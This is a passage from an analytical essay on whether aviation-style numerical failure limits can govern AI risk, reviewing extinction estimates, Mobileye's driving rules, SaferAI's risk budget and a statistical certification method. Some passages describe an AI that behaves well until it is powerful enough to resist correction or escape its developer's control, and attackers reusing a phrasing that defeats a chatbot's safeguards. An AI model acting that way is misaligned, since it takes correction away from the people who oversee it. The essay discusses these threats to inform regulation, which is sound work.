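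The benefits can therefore justify a risk far above Kent's 10^-15, but they don't justify a risk of 1 percent under the economists' preferred assumptions. The model counts benefits only as consumption, which makes the acceptable risk too low because it leaves out lives that AI might save through better medicine. It also gives distant generations very little weight, which makes the acceptable risk too high. With θ at 1.5, the same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

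The model also assumes a planner who acts for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest unusually little fear of such risks. This is a serious difference from aviation, where passengers choose to board.

Safety limits for rockets are stricter for people who have not consented to the risk. According to the LessWrong post, the limits for commercial launches allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most endangered worker but only 1 in a million for the most endangered member of the public. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance that a launch kills its crew, who are volunteers. The limit for a bystander is ten times stricter than the limit for a worker and about 3,700 times stricter than the limit for an astronaut. Air passengers choose to fly, but nearly everyone on Earth is a bystander to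 frontier AI development, so consent is a reason for a stricter limit than the one for air passengers.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies should not decide what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI, and calls for structured public deliberation. It compares this deliberation to the expert consensus behind aviation's 10^-9 limit. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because British regulators reached the number through round estimates and an arbitrary assumption, and there is no sign that they consulted the public. Deliberation about extinction would also have to account for people in other countries, who cannot vote where the companies are based.

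### Weak estimates and no second attempt

The argument's most serious weakness is the extinction estimates. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates ranging from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent, and they describe these as "guesstimates" made without any close historical precedent. Russell testified that he could not tell where the widely quoted figures came from.

Similar estimates can also conceal very different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into the chances that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially well-aligned AI cannot be corrected later (p₄):

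p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who has no idea and puts all four probabilities at 50 percent gets 19 percent. Someone who is certain that the AI will arrive gets 20 percent by giving it a 30 percent chance of taking over, a 30 percent chance of being misaligned and a 50 percent chance of being uncorrectable. The formula resembles a fault tree, but nobody has measured any of its inputs.

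Limits on extinction risk can be guesses too. According to the supplement, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, would accept at most a 3 in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". The physicists were reassured instead by an analysis based on well-established laws, which found no plausible way for the reaction to spread.

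Weak estimates do not excuse AI developers. In aviation, the manufacturer has to prove that an aircraft is safe, and cannot win approval by pointing out that its critics have no reliable estimate of how often it will crash. Kent proposed a similar test for physics experiments. If the best evidence shows only that the risk is below some value, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that value. Nobody has produced evidence that would rule out a 1 percent risk from frontier AI, so by this test people should ask whether they would accept 1 percent. This version of the argument is stronger because it does not depend on whether Amodei or anyone else guessed correctly.

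Extinction would also leave no one to learn from the failure, whereas learning from crashes helped make aviation safe. According to the supplement, investigators' reports on single accidents run to nearly two hundred pages. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must align a sufficiently powerful AI on the first critical attempt, because an AI that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it.

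People can still learn from smaller failures. Kent thought the collider's operators could have begun with cautious experiments to test their understanding before running it at full power. AI developers can investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face hack. How much this helps depends on whether a fatal failure would resemble the smaller ones before it. A cracked fan blade looks much the same before a minor engine failure as before a deadly one, so mechanics can search for cracks. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might give investigators no comparable warning sign.

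## Three proposals for a numerical limit on AI failures

Guesses about extinction may persuade people that AI needs a failure limit, but a regulator would still have to choose the limit and decide what evidence shows that a system meets it. Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to do this and cited aviation as a precedent. The earliest proposal, from 2017, was for self-driving cars.

### One death per billion hours of driving

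Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a limit of 10^-9 deaths per hour of driving. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology. They estimated the rate for human drivers at 10^-6, or one death per million hours. No regulator had asked for a thousandfold improvement, but they thought it reasonable to assume that society would demand one before letting machines drive.

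Aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags inspired the number, according to a footnote. The footnote also gives 10^-9 as the probability of a wing coming off in mid-air, but the aviation limit doesn't cover the airframe's structure. The proposal is much stricter than the aviation limit, which applies to one failure condition at a time. If the proposal covers every death on the road, a self-driving car would need a fatal accident rate about seventy times lower than that of airliners. Elsewhere the paper uses a looser standard, counting only deaths caused by the car's own unsafe decisions.

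The Mobileye researchers did not think road testing could show that a car met the limit. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles. As with flight software, 95 percent confidence would require three times as much testing, or 90 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again. To finish by 2026, a company would have needed about 38,000 cars driving day and night since 2017, with no deaths and no software changes.

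Driving records can therefore support only a more modest claim. A fleet that drove 100 million miles (about 3.3 million hours) without a death would show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below 9 × 10^-7 per hour. That bound is slightly below the human rate but 900 times the proposed limit.

The researchers also rejected the usual shortcuts. Some companies count how often a safety driver has to take over, but a car can score well by staying on easy roads. Simulation can also mislead, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one version of the software may not show how human drivers react to the next. It may never show the new version doing something strange that causes a fatal crash once in 100 million hours, even though that rate is ten times the limit.

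They turned instead to formal rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that express the legal duty of care mathematically. A car must never cause an accident, and it must leave room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The rules cannot guarantee that nobody will hit the car, because a car boxed in on every side cannot escape. But a developer can prove, without driving a billion hours, that the planning software follows them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used theorem-proving software to show that, in a mathematical model of motion, the rules prevent collisions between cars moving forwards or backwards along the road.

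The proof is useful only if the car knows where other vehicles are. For this, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors relied on redundancy, with at least two independent systems to detect each object. They claimed that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to meet the 10^-9 limit. A rough calculation shows why redundancy helps so much. If each system gets through 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is probably below 3 × 10^-5 per hour, and the rate for both together is:

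(3 × 10^-5) × (3 × 10^-5) ≈ 10^-9 per hour

Engineers use the same reasoning for two elevator channels, and it has the same weakness. Heavy fog could blind a camera and a laser sensor at once.

### SaferAI's risk budget

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) begin with the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which they call the risk tolerance. They prefer to state it as the yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where damage is hard to measure, they propose describing a scenario and capping its probability, for example at a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they say developers should set their own, consult the public and explain any large departure from the norms of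 other industries.

They cite the FAA's limit as a precedent for one set by a regulator. They describe 10^-9 as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and convert it to one accident per 114,155 plane-years. But the limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the conversion assumes that the plane flies continuously. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. If it had one hundred failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would have a catastrophic failure about every 3,300 years. These mistakes do not affect the framework, which does not use the number.

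Under SaferAI's proposal, a developer divides the risk tolerance among the capabilities it wants to build, and the shares can reflect each capability's benefits. It might give coding a large share because coding is valuable, and so accept a higher risk of cyberattacks. British regulators had divided their target for aircraft systems into a hundred equal parts.

The developer then needs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through the model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by counting the conversations each month in which users get past them. The risk model gives the minimum performance that the safeguards must reach for a given tolerance and test score. If they fall short, the developer must stop development until they improve. Campos and colleagues want these measurements to continue throughout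 training, because a model could escape its developer's control before release, whereas a new aircraft endangers few people until it flies.

They illustrate the method with an invented rule. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1 percent. But the security levels describe how hard a model is to steal, and they don't stop a paying customer from using it for an attack. The framework has a separate category of indicators for misuse by customers, and a real rule for cyberattacks would also need an indicator from that category.

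### From test scores to dollars

Campos and his co-authors had to invent the example's numbers because linking a test score to a probability of damage was still difficult. SaferAI made a first attempt the following month in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked cybersecurity experts about one step of an attack on a large company, creating and installing malware, and told them that a criminal group would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI. The experts estimated 30 to 35 percent with the language models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

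A success rate is only one part of the risk. SaferAI multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that malware is the only obstacle, and that a successful attack costs $2 million:

50 × 20 × 0.25 × $2 million = $500 million per year

If AI raises the success rate to 35 percent, the expected loss grows to $700 million. If it also doubles the number of groups, the expected loss reaches $1.4 billion. The estimated number of attackers can therefore matter more than the success rate, although it is harder to link to a test score.

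In December 2025 SaferAI applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI of the time raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The researchers attributed the decrease partly to assumptions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how the estimates were produced.

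Human experts had estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI approached 43 experts for it, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and his co-authors advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

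Even if these estimates were reliable, they would not quite measure what the invented rule limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), gives "90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion" as an example of a result. This describes how sure the experts are about an average. The rule limits the chance of one very bad year, which can differ greatly between two dangers with the same average. For example, a certain loss of $5 million a year and a 1 percent annual chance of losing $500 million have the same expected cost.

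A commenter on SaferAI's LessWrong summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, raised a more basic objection. The commenter thought experts should estimate the total damage directly, since multiplying separate factors misses how people react. For example, more criminals take up an attack that pays well, and companies spend more on defence when losses rise. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate factors show where the risk comes from. It conceded that its models treat the factors as independent, and that it had not tested whether direct estimates of the total would be better. Separate factors help a developer decide which safeguard to improve, but the objection is more serious for a regulator enforcing a limit, who mainly needs the total to be right.

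Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which used SaferAI's approach to look for minimum standards that all developers could share. They added a multiplier for how a company releases a model, set at 1 for public access through the company's own service, lower for restricted access and potentially higher if anyone can download the model. They described all their success rates, attack volumes and multipliers for cyberattacks as illustrative, and judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

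Observing the actual damage would not settle the matter soon. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's frontier AI law counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion a year from AI in figures this uncertain, though investigators might trace a single large attack to a model.

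### A certificate for a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box*, an April 2026 paper by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, separates choosing a limit from testing whether a system meets it. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must handle, ε. For a car's camera, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in exchange for getting around.

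The second stage is statistical. Software takes an image that the system classifies correctly, such as a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how confident the system was in its best wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability that a wrong answer would win. The software repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a safety margin from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality:

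margin = √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of images and α is the accepted chance that the true failure rate is above the calculated bound. The system passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than δ. Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the developer has to repeat it after any material update.

Suppose an authority sets δ at 0.001 and accepts a 1 percent chance of error. A developer tests 10,000 images and finds an average failure rate of 0.0004, less than half the limit. The margin of error is about 0.015, so the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly sixteen times the limit and the system fails. With the same average, the developer would need to test about 6.4 million images for the system to pass.

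Much of this burden comes from the formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 2.3 million images even with an average failure rate of zero. An exact calculation for independent pass-or-fail tests requires only about 4,600 images without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and might keep safe systems off the market.

Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour of operation, taken from aviation. They point out that a developer can calculate in advance how many images the test needs, but they do not give the number. With no failures and the same 1 percent chance of error, the test needs about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The exact method would need 4.6 billion images. A computer could process that many, but the images would have to be independent and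 realistic. The example is a proof of concept and reports no failure rate for a real brake.

It also compares an hourly limit with a test that measures the chance of an error per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 10^-9 per image would mean 3.6 × 10^-5 errors per hour. An error on one image might not cause a crash, but the developer would have to show how many errors in a row would. Pai's airport-sign example included that step.

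The bell curve may also fit poorly far out in the tail, where the dangerous errors are. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of a few thousand altered images will rarely contain anything beyond four. The developer can check the fit near the middle of the curve but has to assume it in the tail.

### Expert consensus and the real derivation

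Levy and Perl want a public debate to settle δ, and describe aviation's figure as the result of "decades of expert deliberation and public commitment". The British regulators' rough derivation does not fit that description. The later history fits it somewhat better, since the FAA kept the number through two revisions of its guidance over four decades. But the agency relied on the service record and did not reconsider how much risk the public would accept.

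Aviation regulators had an accident record to start from, so they could adapt an existing level of safety. Levy and Perl recognise that many uses of AI have no such record, so a public debate would have to create a standard. This is a good reason to hold the debate, whether or not aviation held one.

They also treat the 10^-9 limit for flight controls as proof that developers can verify that very complex systems meet such limits, although manufacturers leave out software errors when they calculate the probability of failure.

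### Which parts carry over to frontier models

The proposals borrow different things from aviation:

| | Self-driving cars (2017) | SaferAI framework (2025) | Statistical certificate (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event limited | Death in a road accident | Chosen level of damage, or a described scenario | Wrong output under specified disturbances |
| Unit | Hour of driving | Year | Hour of operation in the braking example |
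| Who sets the limit | The researchers, by assumption | Regulators, or developers until regulators act | A public authority |
| Evidence | Formal proof for planning, recorded data for sensors | Test scores, safeguard measurements and expert estimates | Statistical test with a safety margin |
| Taken from aviation | The number | A limit set by a regulator | The number, and a publicly set limit |

The numerical limit is the least useful part for frontier models. It was too strict for road tests to confirm even in cars, where everyone agrees what counts as an hour of driving or a death, so the Mobileye researchers wrote rules for careful driving instead. Nobody can write equivalent rules for every answer a general-purpose model might give, because the harm often depends on who is asking and what they do next.

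AI developers can partly adopt the method of dividing a total risk among its causes, but only if they account for attackers. In their braking example, Levy and Perl multiply the chance of failure in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then add the results. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on 10 percent of requests with a certain odd phrasing, and one ordinary request in a million has it. The phrasing then adds only 10^-7 to the total chance of failure per request. Once attackers discover the phrasing, they may use it in nearly all their requests, and their success rate will approach 10 percent. Levy and Perl avoid this problem by excluding hostile attacks from the certificate, which makes it unsuitable for the misuse that worries people most.

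The certificate is also hard to apply to language models when nobody is attacking them. Its formal guarantee holds only if the scores fit a bell curve, and with random typing errors they often don't. In one check on text, the method estimated that a model would withstand such errors 94.44 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94.61 percent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. Levy and Perl also cite evidence that small changes in wording or format make leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

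SaferAI's version of the budget suits frontier models better because its risk estimates include how many attackers there are and how often they try. But the budget covers only listed scenarios, and the list of nine kinds of cyberattack leaves out anything a new model makes possible for the first time. A developer could reserve part of the budget for unlisted dangers, but it would have to guess how much.

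Setting the limit in public is the part of aviation's approach that carries over best to AI, because it does not depend on a particular way of measuring risk. Before developers test their next models, a regulator could announce how much yearly damage is tolerable, which would make it harder for developers to adjust the standard to fit their results. With risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, the regulator could not use the limit as a simple pass mark, but it could still require stronger safeguards from a developer whose estimate came close to the limit.

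The regulator could also set public limits for parts of the system that developers can measure, as Canada's nuclear regulators did. For example, it could require that a filter miss no more than 1 in 1,000 attacks from a large collection of known attacks. A developer could show this with 99 percent confidence if the filter caught all of about 4,600 attacks drawn at random from the collection. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the collection, so the regulator would have to add new ones as attackers invented them and make the developer repeat the test.
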